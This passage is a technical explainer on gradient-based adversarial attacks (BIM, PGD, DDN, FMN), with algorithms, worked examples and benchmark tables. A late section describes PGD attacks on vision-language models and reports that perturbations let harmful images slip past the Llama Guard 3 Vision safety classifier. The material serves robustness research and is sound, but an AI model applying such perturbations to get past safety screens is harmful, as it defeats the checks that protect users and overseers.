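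| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under BIM | Median smallest L∞, FGSM | Median smallest L∞, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Adversarially trained with PGD | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Adversarially trained with TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 0.047 | 0.037 |
| Diverse ensemble | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 0.037 | 0.008 |

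On the undefended network, BIM's median distortion was about half a grey level, which is smaller than the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store. BIM needed roughly a fifth to a quarter less distortion than FGSM on the adversarially trained networks.

The reduction in L2 distortion varies more. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019), FGSM succeeded on 89% of MNIST digits with a mean L2 distortion of 5.02, while BIM succeeded on all of them with a mean of 2.69. On Inception v3, BIM raised the success rate from 97% to 100% but lowered the mean distortion only from 5.92 to 5.54.

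The gap between the two attacks also affects how robust a defence appears. In Dong, Fu and colleagues' benchmark, the diverse ensemble and the network adversarially trained with PGD both had 56.0% accuracy under FGSM. Under BIM, accuracy fell to 12.2% for the ensemble and 48.3% for the adversarially trained network.

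## What does PGD add to BIM?

Projected gradient descent takes the same steps as BIM but starts at a random point within the budget, and an attacker can run it again from other random points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made it the standard fixed-budget attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They wanted a reliable way to find the highest loss within the budget because they were training networks to keep that loss low.

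### The algorithm

For an L∞ budget ε, a step size α, K steps and R starts, PGD works as follows:

1. Change every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε, and clip the image to the valid range.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image and move every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result onto the set of valid images within ε of the original.
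4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
5. Start again from a new random point, R times in all, and keep the image with the highest loss. An attacker who only wants an error can stop at the first misclassified image.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)))

where Π stands for the projection. The name contains "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. With 100 steps and 20 starts, the attack takes 2,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

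*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of PGD that checks the image after every step, so a run that enters the misclassified region and then leaves it still counts as a success.

### Projection under L∞ and L2

Under an L∞ limit, PGD's projection is the same as BIM's clipping. Under an L2 limit, the projection rescales any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

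The perturbation (3, −4, 0) from the first section has an L2 norm of 5 grey levels. With ε = 3, the L∞ projection clips it to (3, −3, 0), which changes its direction, while the L2 projection rescales it to (1.8, −2.4, 0) and preserves its direction. After rescaling, the attack still has to clip pixel values to the valid range, but this only shrinks individual changes, so the perturbation stays within the budget.

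The L2 attack also replaces the sign step with the normalised-gradient step, α · g/‖g‖₂. Once the perturbation reaches length ε, the projection removes any extra length, so a step that would lengthen the perturbation changes only its direction.

### Which attack is BIM and which is PGD?

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues credited BIM, the multi-step version of FGSM, to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, and called it "essentially projected gradient descent". By that description, BIM and L∞ PGD are the same algorithm, and the random start is a choice about how to run it.

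In software libraries, PGD differs from BIM in its random start. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) implements BIM as L∞ PGD with no random start. The manual also describes projection after every step as the main difference between the two attacks, which cannot be right because BIM clips after every step too. In the cleverhans library, by Papernot and colleagues, users can turn PGD into BIM by switching off the random start.

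Research papers use the names less consistently. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Gazo and colleagues, 2019) uses "PGD" for an L2 attack that starts at the original image. The clearest usage keeps "BIM" for the L∞ attack that starts at the original image and "PGD" for attacks with a random start. Readers comparing published results should still check the starting point, the norm and the number of restarts, because the name alone doesn't specify them.

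### What a random start changes

A one-pixel example shows how BIM can get stuck. Let δ be the change to the pixel in grey levels, with ε = 4, and suppose there are two wrong classes, A and B. Class A's logit is 2.1 − 0.4δ below the true class's logit, and class B's is 3.5 + δ below it. Brightening the pixel therefore narrows the gap for A, and darkening it narrows the gap for B. The attack changes δ to reduce the smaller gap.

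At the original image, the gap to class A is 2.1 and the gap to class B is 3.5, so BIM brightens the pixel until δ = 4. The gap to class A is then 0.5, and the label does not change. Running BIM again gives the same result. Yet an adversarial example exists, because the label changes to B once δ falls below −3.5.

The two gaps are equal at δ = −1, and any run that starts below that point darkens the pixel to −4 and succeeds. A random start falls below −1 with probability 3/8, so at least one of ten random starts succeeds with probability 1 − (5/8)¹⁰, or about 99%.

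Gowal and colleagues used a similar example and measured how often the problem arises in random linear classifiers. They sampled a million three-class classifiers and ran PGD from two random starts on each. When an adversarial example existed, PGD found one 96.2% of the time, or 92.4% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable.

A single random start makes very little difference on a real network. When Yang and colleagues ran seven-step PGD on their robust CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 43.20% from a random start and 43.27% from the original image, a gap of about seven images in 10,000.

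A random start can even weaken an attack that has only one step. Mądry and colleagues compared plain FGSM with a version that first makes a small random change to the image. The random change lowered accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1% on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, but raised it from 56.1% to 60.3% on an adversarially trained network of the same design. This is probably because the gradient at the original image is already a good guide on the second network, so the random change wastes part of the perturbation budget.

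The random start is useful in practice because it makes restarts possible. Twenty runs of PGD on the same image and network can produce twenty different adversarial examples, whereas BIM produces the same one every time.

### The loss landscape

A network's loss can have many local maxima within the budget, which are points where every small allowed move lowers the loss. An attack that climbs the gradient may stop at one with a relatively low loss. To examine how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until the loss stopped rising, using both ordinarily trained and adversarially trained networks.

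For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range and had no outliers. In shorter tests with 20 starts per image, the loss also rose similarly from each start and levelled off after a few steps. The adversarially trained networks ended at far lower losses than the ordinary ones.

The maxima lay far apart, typically about as far as two random points within the budget, a distance of about 1.4 in L2 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255. The perturbations were roughly at right angles to one another. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. PGD had therefore found many separate peaks of similar height. Unlike an FGSM step, some of its perturbations pointed away from the gradient at the original image.

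### The first-order conjecture

A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the clustered losses that no first-order attack will find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a standard definition of security considers only attackers with limited computing time. They argued that a defence against first-order attacks covers most of what an attacker can do in practice, since researchers train almost all networks with first-order methods.

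Mądry's group acknowledged that the experiment could have missed isolated maxima with a much higher loss. If a share p of the starting points leads to such a maximum, the probability that 100,000 random starts all miss it is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.003%. The experiment is therefore good evidence against larger shares for the images tested, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones. In high dimensions, even a wide region can have a tiny share of the volume. For example, a box half as wide as the allowed region in each of MNIST's 784 dimensions fills about one part in 10²³⁶ of that region.

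Runs from different starting points can also end with similar losses but different labels. If the highest loss reachable for an image is close to the loss at which its label changes, one run may end just below that threshold and another just above it, so restarts can find a misclassification that a single run misses.

Methods that do not use gradients have found adversarial examples that PGD missed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes an exact solver that succeeded on every image where PGD did, and on some where PGD failed. PGD missed more of these at larger perturbation budgets. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) reports that another optimisation method succeeded on 30% of the images where PGD had failed.

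*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example of PGD missing an adversarial example. PGD took 200 steps from each of 10 random starts on an image of a handwritten 8, with ε = 0.1, and the network still labelled the result an 8. An exact solver found a change within the same limit that made the network label the image a 2. From much of the allowed region, the gradient led away from that change. Such cases show that withstanding PGD does not prove a network is robust, but they do not refute the conjecture, which concerns only first-order attacks.

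### Attack strength in 2017

Mądry and colleagues tested PGD on networks they had trained against it. The step size was 0.01 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale for MNIST and 2 on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10.

| Images and budget | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | None | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
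| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 grey levels | None | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also used PGD to optimise Carlini and Wagner's loss in place of cross-entropy. This attack left 94.0% accuracy on MNIST after 40 steps and 46.8% on CIFAR-10 after 30. It was slightly weaker than the paper's best ordinary PGD attack on each dataset.

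The gaps between attacks look small because the networks were robust. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained version of the wider CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.2% to 32.7% under FGSM and to 3.5% under 20-step PGD. The best networks in RobustBench's ranking are now far more robust than those in the table.

Later attacks on the same group's public challenge networks offer a test of the conjecture. Gowal and colleagues gave PGD far more computation and tuned its settings:

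| Network | Attack | Steps × starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD, challenge leaderboard | 100 × 50 | 89.62% |
| MNIST | PGD, tuned | 100 × 50 | 89.03% |
| MNIST | PGD, tuned | 1,000 × 1,800 | 88.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, challenge leaderboard | 20 × 10 | 45.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, tuned | 20 × 10 | 45.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, tuned | 1,000 × 180 | 44.51% |

On CIFAR-10, using 900 times as many gradient computations lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Gowal's group also designed a first-order attack called MultiTargeted, which picks a different wrong class for each run and raises that class's logit relative to the true class's. In the one-pixel example above, a run aimed at class B would succeed from any starting point. With the same number of gradient computations as the largest PGD attack, MultiTargeted lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 44.05%, but on MNIST it was slightly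 weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 88.43%.

These results support the conjecture for the two networks that inspired it. A better first-order attack existed for CIFAR-10, but its advantage was less than half a percentage point. The results provide little evidence about networks with uninformative gradients, on which PGD can fail badly.

### Steps, step size and restarts

PGD's steps must be able to cover more distance than BIM's, because a pixel value that starts near one edge of the budget may have to cross the whole allowed range. In the CIFAR-10 attack above, seven steps of two grey levels cover 14 levels, but the allowed range is 16 levels wide, so a value that starts within two levels of one edge cannot reach the other. If the starting points are uniform and the limits on valid pixel values do not interfere, one value in eight starts too far from its target edge to reach it. Twenty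 steps cover 40 levels, enough to cross the whole range and change direction several times.

A fixed step size also limits how close the attack can get to the best perturbation. If the best value for a pixel lies inside the budget, the sign step keeps jumping over it, as happened to the second pixel in the BIM example, and taking more steps does not solve this. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compares PGD at several fixed step sizes with Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. With fixed steps, the loss and the robust accuracy soon levelled off, while Auto-PGD kept improving.

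Gowal and colleagues found that the common combination of sign steps of about ε/10 and cross-entropy loss was never the best choice on any dataset or model they had tested over the previous year. They usually try Adam first, an optimiser that uses past gradients to adapt the step for each pixel value. They begin with a step size of 0.1 and divide it by ten after half the steps and again after three-quarters. They also replace cross-entropy with the margin loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class, although the two losses usually perform about equally well.

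Tuning an attack can matter more than running it for many steps. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, the public leaderboard listed 56.53% accuracy after 1,000 sign steps at ε = 0.031. Gowal's group reduced accuracy to 54.05% with tuned PGD, using 50 steps from each of 20 starts, also 1,000 gradient computations per image.

How much restarts help depends on the network. In the 2017 MNIST results, increasing the number of starts from one to 20 at 40 steps lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, while increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 with one start lowered it by 1.4. But the 20 starts took 800 gradients per image, compared with 100 for the single longer run. On four robust CIFAR-10 networks, Gowal's group found that extra restarts soon stopped helping. One MultiTargeted run per wrong class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

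They attribute the difference to the shape of the loss. The MNIST network was highly nonlinear around the test images, so different starting points led the attack to different places. The CIFAR-10 networks were almost linear there, and the main difficulty was choosing which wrong class to target. They advise tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with a single start, then using any remaining computation for restarts.

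### Is the sign function necessary?

Mądry and colleagues used the sign of the gradient because it made the step size easier to choose. With the sign, each step moves a pixel value by exactly α, however steep the loss is. A raw gradient can be so small that the step size has to be very large. Yang and colleagues searched step sizes from 1 to at least 30,000 for the raw-gradient version.

Simply removing the sign function weakened the attack in most of the tests. On a robust CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy after seven steps was 43.2% with the sign and 44.5% without it. At 16/255, the figures were 14.2% and 19.1%. Without the sign, only 59.1% of pixel values reached the edge of the 8/255 budget, far fewer than with it.

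Yang's group argues that repeated clipping is also a cause, because it discards the size of past gradients. Suppose ε is eight grey levels, and the raw gradient moves a pixel up by 20 levels and then down by three. Clipping after each step leaves the pixel 8 levels above its original value, then 5, so the small second step partly undoes the large first one. The group's method, mentioned in the section on BIM, stores the unclipped total, 17, and clips it only when computing the gradient or producing the final image, so the pixel stays 8 levels up. At 16/255, the method also beat the sign step, leaving 13.4% accuracy.

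They also offer a theorem in support of large steps. For a network with one hidden layer, it gives an upper bound on how much the loss can rise in one step, and this bound grows with the change in the perturbation. But the bound does not establish that a larger change will raise the loss more.

The sign function is therefore useful but not essential. Its advantage depends on how the rest of the attack handles gradient sizes, and the gap between Yang's method and ordinary PGD narrowed with more steps. The choice of whether to use the sign is rarely an issue under an L2 limit, because the normalised gradient keeps the relative sizes of the pixel derivatives.

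### PGD on vision-language models

Researchers now also use PGD on models that answer questions about pictures. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) attacks two models with downloadable weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. It uses 500 image-question pairs drawn at random from VQA v2, a standard test set, and alters only the images. These models produce text instead of a class label, so the attack raises the loss on the output text.

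The attack was untargeted and white-box, with L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 255/255. It took five steps of half a grey level at the smallest budget and 30 steps of 16 levels at the largest. An answer counted as correct if it matched, contained or was contained in one of the human answers.

| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 128/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 67.4% | 51.4% |
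| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8% | 36.2% | 33.0% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 31.4% |

The last Llama figure comes from a separate run with a clean accuracy of 41.6%. Fox and colleagues conclude that both models are vulnerable, but that Llama is more robust because its accuracy fell less at large budgets.

The first conclusion is sound, but the second is doubtful because Llama already got most answers wrong on clean inputs and so had less accuracy to lose. Its clean accuracy was far below the 75.2% that its developer, Meta, reports on the full test set, and Fox's group suspects a problem in its own setup, such as the prompt format.

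The attack also seems to have been weak at large budgets. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 128/255, so an ideal attack cannot do worse with the larger budget. Yet Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 37.4%, slightly more than the sampling error of three to four points that Fox's group reports. At 128/255 an attacker could turn the whole picture a uniform grey. Some questions are easy to guess without a picture, which may explain part of the remaining accuracy, but the results are better read as a lower bound on the damage PGD can do.

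Fox's group cites other work that found larger effects. In Meta's own tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens images and text for harmful content, PGD at 8/255 raised the model's misclassification rate for harmful content from 21% to 70%.

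## How does DDN search for the smallest L2 perturbation?

Like PGD, DDN alternates a gradient step with a projection, but it changes the permitted length of the perturbation as it runs. It reduces the length whenever the current image fools the network and increases it otherwise. Rony and colleagues designed the attack in 2018 because the methods that gave the smallest L2 distortions at the time needed thousands of gradient computations per image.

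### Attacks that put a price on distortion

The earliest of those methods came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They wanted the closest valid image that a network would assign to a chosen label l. Since they could not solve that problem directly, they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the loss for the chosen label:

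c‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, l), subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients, and repeated the optimisation for different values of c. Because c multiplies the length here, the closest image comes from the largest c that still produces the chosen label. The paper instead describes a search for the smallest c that works, which looks like a slip. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it is only an approximation.

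On six small MNIST classifiers, this attack needed an average root-mean-square perturbation of between 0.058 and 0.14 per pixel. Multiplying by √784 = 28 gives L2 distortions of about 1.6 to 3.9.

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum but put the weight on the other term:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + C · f(x + δ)

In a targeted attack, f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, or zero if the target's logit is already higher. The method also writes each pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimises w with Adam. This expression always lies between 0 and 1, so the pixel values don't need clipping.

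A linear classifier shows why no single C suits every image. Suppose the true class leads by a margin m and the gradient of that margin has length s. The nearest point on the decision boundary is m/s away, but the weighted sum has its minimum there only if C is at least 2m/s². For the three-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, m = 1.4 and s² = 6, so C must be at least 0.47. With the same margin and a gradient one tenth as long, C would have to be at least 47. On MNIST, Rony's group found a range from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

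In the linear case a larger C does no harm, but on a real network it makes the first steps too greedy, so they move towards whatever changes the label soonest, regardless of distance. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with C below 0.1 and always succeeded with C above 1, but with more distortion than necessary. They therefore searched for the smallest C that worked. In 70% of cases, this gave a distortion within 5% of the best they could get from any C.

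Cross-entropy made C even harder to choose. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image, compared with 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of C large enough to start the attack is therefore about 500,000 times too large once the attack reaches that example. This is why they replaced cross-entropy with a difference between logits.

The search over C makes the attack slow. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values per image when they compared loss functions, and Rony's group used nine. Both ran up to 10,000 iterations for each value.

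### DeepFool

A much faster predecessor avoids the weight altogether. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as linear around the current image and jump to the nearest decision boundary of that linear model. With two classes and a score z whose sign gives the label, the step is

−z · ∇z / ‖∇z‖₂²

On the three-pixel classifier this gives −(1.4/6) × (2, −1, 1), or (−0.47, 0.23, −0.23), with an L2 length of 0.57. This length is exactly the distance to the boundary because the score is linear. With more classes, DeepFool computes the distance to each class's linearised boundary and steps towards the nearest.

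On a real network the step usually misses the true boundary, so the attack linearises the network again at the new point and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure the input has crossed the boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool, L-BFGS and FGSM on a CIFAR-10 network, measuring each perturbation's L2 length as a fraction of the image's. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.023 and took 1.1 seconds per image. L-BFGS's averaged 0.024 and took more than 50 seconds. FGSM took 0.18 seconds, but its perturbations averaged 0.12 with ε set to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of the images.

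DeepFool stops at the first misclassified image it reaches. If the path to that image was curved, another misclassified image a short way along the decision boundary may be closer to the original, but DeepFool does not look for it. The DeepFool paper describes the method as greedy and says it does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

### The DDN algorithm

DDN starts with a perturbation δ of zero and a target length ε of 1. In each of K iterations, it does the following:

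1. Compute the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image. In a targeted attack, use the loss for the target label and reverse the gradient's sign.
2. Divide the gradient by its L2 length and multiply it by the step size α.
3. Add the result to the current perturbation.
4. Look at the label of the image from before this step. If it was wrong, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If it was right, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
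5. Rescale the new perturbation so that its length is exactly ε.
6. Add it to the original image and clip every pixel value to the valid range. Optionally, round each value to one of the 256 grey levels.

At the end, DDN returns the misclassified image with the smallest distortion from the whole run, which is often not the last one.

Read literally, the paper's pseudocode adds each step to the previous perturbation as it was before rescaling, but the paper's explanation and diagram start from the rescaled image, as in the steps above.

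Suppose the perturbation is (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5, the normalised gradient is (1, 0), α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. The gradient step changes the perturbation to (0.4, 0.4), and DDN then rescales it without changing its direction. If the current image was misclassified, the new length is 0.475 and the perturbation becomes (0.336, 0.336). If not, the new length is 0.525 and the perturbation becomes (0.371, 0.371).

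DDN is called "decoupled" because it takes the perturbation's direction from the gradient and sets its length separately, based on the predicted label. Penalty attacks use a constant C to balance raising the loss against shortening the perturbation at each step. DDN doesn't use this constant, so it doesn't have to search for a good value.

DDN rescales every perturbation so that the perturbed image lies exactly on the sphere of radius ε around the original, stretching the perturbation if necessary, whereas the projection in L2 PGD can only shorten it.

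### Why DDN normalises the gradient

A trained network often gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, which makes the cross-entropy gradient tiny at the start of an attack. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the score, where p is the probability of the true class. If p falls from 0.9999 to 0.5 as the image moves to the decision boundary, this factor grows 5,000-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.5. A step that is a fixed multiple of the raw gradient would barely move the image at first and might move it far past the boundary later.

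Normalisation gives every step length α wherever the image is, so DDN can use cross-entropy despite the problem that Carlini and Wagner found with it. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the distance term in a weighted sum. This does not affect DDN, which uses only the predicted label to decide whether to shrink or grow the perturbation.

The perturbation's direction stops changing when the gradient points the same way. The sphere of radius ε then just touches the decision boundary, as it must at the boundary point closest to the original input. But this also happens at points that are closest only within their own neighbourhood, so DDN, like any gradient attack, can miss the smallest perturbation.

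### How the length closes in on the boundary

Once the direction has settled, the length moves back and forth across the boundary. One decrease followed by one increase multiplies it by

(1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ²

With γ = 0.05 this is 0.9975, so each pair of iterations lowers both lengths by 0.25%. On the three-pixel classifier, the direction is correct from the first step and the boundary lies at a distance of 0.5715. Ignoring clipping and rounding, the lengths run as follows:

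| Iteration | Length ε | Misclassified? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0500 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9975 | yes |
| 12 | 0.5972 | yes |
| 13 | 0.5674 | no |
| 14 | 0.5957 | yes |
| 15 | 0.5660 | no |
| 16 | 0.5943 | yes |
| 46 | 0.5724 | yes |
| 48 | 0.5709 | no |
| 49 | 0.5995 | yes |
| 87 | 0.5716 | yes |
| 100 | 0.5913 | yes |

The length falls by 5% at a time until iteration 13, when it drops below the distance to the boundary. After that, the successful lengths slowly decrease. At iteration 48, even the longer length of the pair is too short, so DDN lengthens the perturbation a second time and the slow decrease starts again. The best result, at iteration 87, is within 0.02% of the true distance. The last image is more than 3% too far away, which is why DDN keeps the best one.

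The length slowly drifts down because the rule is slightly asymmetric. If DDN divided by 1 + γ instead of multiplying by 1 − γ, a decrease and an increase would cancel exactly. The length would then alternate between the same two values for the rest of the run, and the distortion could stay up to 5% too large.

### The default settings

Rony's group used a starting length of 1 and γ = 0.05 in every experiment. They chose γ so that DDN could reach the smallest perturbation an 8-bit image can hold, which is a change of one grey level in one pixel value. Its L2 norm is 1/255. Because the attack rounds pixel values, they required the length to fall below 1.5/255, or 3/510. If the length shrinks in each of K iterations, this means

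ε₀(1 − γ)ᴷ < 3/510, so γ > 1 − (3/(510 ε₀))^(1/K)

With ε₀ = 1 and K = 100, the right-hand side is 0.0501, which they rounded to 0.05. The condition is a rule of thumb, since DDN's first iteration normally lengthens the perturbation. For 1,000 iterations, the formula would allow a γ of about 0.005, which would make the search much finer, but they kept 0.05.

The step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 along half a cosine wave:

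α = 0.01 + ½ (1 − 0.01)(1 + cos(πk/K))

The step size is 0.505 at iteration 50 of 100, 0.155 at iteration 75 and 0.034 at iteration 90, so the attack takes large steps for much of the run and small ones near the end.

How much a step turns the perturbation depends on the ratio of the step size α to the perturbation's length. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, where DDN's typical distortion is about 0.13, a step of length 1 perpendicular to the perturbation turns it by 83 degrees, almost replacing it with the latest gradient. A step of 0.01 turns it by more than 4 degrees there, but by only 0.4 degrees at a typical MNIST distortion of 1.4. With its default step sizes, DDN therefore searches more finely on some datasets than on others.

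### The original untargeted results

Rony's group attacked 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had the same designs as Carlini and Wagner's, and the ImageNet network was Inception v3. None of the three had any defence. The table gives the Carlini–Wagner attack both at full strength and with a limit of 100 iterations at one fixed C:

| Images | Attack | Success rate | Mean L2 | Median L2 | Gradients per image |
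|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, full | 100% | 1.396 | 1.412 | 54,007 |
| | Carlini–Wagner, limited | 99.4% | 1.592 | 1.641 | 100 |
| | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.969 | 2.291 | 98 |
| | DDN, 100 iterations | 100% | 1.456 | 1.451 | 100 |
| | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 100% | 1.424 | 1.434 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, full | 100% | 0.154 | 0.145 | 36,009 |
| | Carlini–Wagner, limited | 99.8% | 0.173 | 0.162 | 91 |
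| | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 0.150 | 25 |
| | DDN, 100 iterations | 100% | 0.150 | 0.133 | 100 |
| | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 100% | 0.148 | 0.132 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, full | 100% | 0.469 | 0.398 | 21,309 |
| | Carlini–Wagner, limited | 100% | 0.986 | 0.959 | 48 |
| | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 0.266 | 41 |
| | DDN, 100 iterations | 99.6% | 0.383 | 0.323 | 100 |
| | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 100% | 0.362 | 0.319 | 1,000 |

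These results support the paper's main claim about speed, though they are dated because the networks were undefended and stronger attacks have since appeared. On CIFAR-10, DDN found a smaller median distortion in 100 gradient computations than the full Carlini–Wagner attack found in about 36,000. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack's median distortion was about 3% smaller than DDN's. For the 1,000 ImageNet images, 100 iterations of DDN took just under 10 minutes on one graphics card, while the full Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours.

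In the comparison at 100 iterations, Rony's group tuned the older attack's learning rate and C separately for each dataset but kept DDN's settings fixed. This favored the older attack, yet DDN still produced smaller distortions on all three datasets. Running DDN ten times longer lowered its median distortion by only about 1%.

On ImageNet, however, DeepFool's median distortion was 18% lower than DDN's after 100 iterations. DeepFool's 1.5% failure rate is far too small to explain the difference. Its mean distortion was also slightly lower, although the mean excludes failed attacks.

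Rounding may account for part of the gap. Rony's group rounded DDN's images to 256 levels in every iteration but mentioned no such step for DeepFool. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, so an L2 distortion of 0.266 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.13 of a grey level, which rounding would erase. After rounding, every changed value differs by at least one whole level, so an L2 distortion of 0.323 can change at most about 6,800 values, or 2.5% of them. Carlini and Wagner had already warned that attacks this precise cannot ignore rounding. They rounded after the optimisation and, if the attack then failed, repaired the image by changing one pixel value at a time.

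### Targeted attacks

In the targeted tests, Rony's group attacked each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image once for each of the nine wrong classes, and each ImageNet image once for each of 100 random classes. After 1,000 iterations, DDN's mean L2 distortion was 1.951 on MNIST and 0.287 on CIFAR-10. The full Carlini–Wagner attack did slightly better, with 1.948 and 0.280.

On ImageNet, DDN's mean distortion was 1.03 after 100 iterations and 0.84 after 1,000, compared with 0.96 for Carlini–Wagner. The Carlini–Wagner figure is only a rough comparison because Rony's group took it from the 2016 paper instead of running the attack on their own images.

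The attacks differed more clearly when the target was the hardest class for each image. With about 100 iterations and a fixed C, the Carlini–Wagner attack reached that class on 31.7% of MNIST images and 66.2% of ImageNet images, while DDN reached it on 100% and 99.5%. A badly chosen C hurts the attack more when the target is far away, and 100 iterations are too few to correct it.

### FMN extends the idea to other norms

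DDN's rescaling step suits the L2 norm but works badly for some others. The L0 norm, for instance, counts how many pixel values have changed. Multiplying a perturbation by 0.95 makes every change smaller but doesn't reduce that count.

In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), Pintor, Roli and colleagues replaced DDN's rescaling with a projection. Their fast minimum-norm attack, FMN, keeps the perturbation within a distance ε instead of exactly at that distance, and adjusts ε as it runs. For L∞ and L2, the projection is the same as PGD's. For L0, it keeps only the ε largest changes. For L1, the sum of the absolute changes, it uses an existing projection algorithm.

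FMN also needs no starting length. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the decision boundary as DeepFool does, by treating the network as linear:

ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L / ‖∇L‖_q

Here L is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, and q is the norm paired with p (L2 pairs with itself, and L1 with L∞). At the three-pixel classifier's original image, the L2 estimate is 1.4/√6 = 0.57 and the L∞ estimate is 1.4/4 = 0.35, and both are exact. DDN needed 13 iterations to reduce the L2 distance from 1.05 to roughly 0.57.

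After the first success, FMN multiplies ε by 1 − γ when the image is misclassified and by 1 + γ when it is not, as DDN does. But FMN decays γ towards 0.0001, so the swings across the boundary get smaller, and after a success ε never exceeds the smallest distortion found so far. FMN also replaces cross-entropy with the logit difference L. An attacker can start FMN from an already misclassified image, which a ten-step binary search first brings close to the boundary.

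Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with 1,000 queries per run, trying several settings for each image and keeping the best result. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had adversarially trained, FMN's median L1 distortion was 3.04, compared with 3.75 and 4.79 for the two other L1 attacks, which both move along the decision boundary. Under L∞, the three attacks had nearly equal medians, from 0.032 to 0.033. Under L2, the median was 0.61 for FMN and 0.64 for DDN.

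FMN was also fast. On many of the networks, it came within 10% of its final distortion after 10 to 30 queries.

A minimum-norm attack can also compete with PGD at a fixed budget, since every perturbation it finds within the budget counts as a success. On ResNet18, an ImageNet network, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of images at an L2 budget of 0.15, and PGD on 61.7%. At an L∞ budget of 0.0004, the success rates were 55.2% for FMN and 51.0% for PGD. That budget is a tenth of a grey level, too small for ordinary image files to store the perturbations, so the comparison is useful for judging the search algorithms but not practical attacks.

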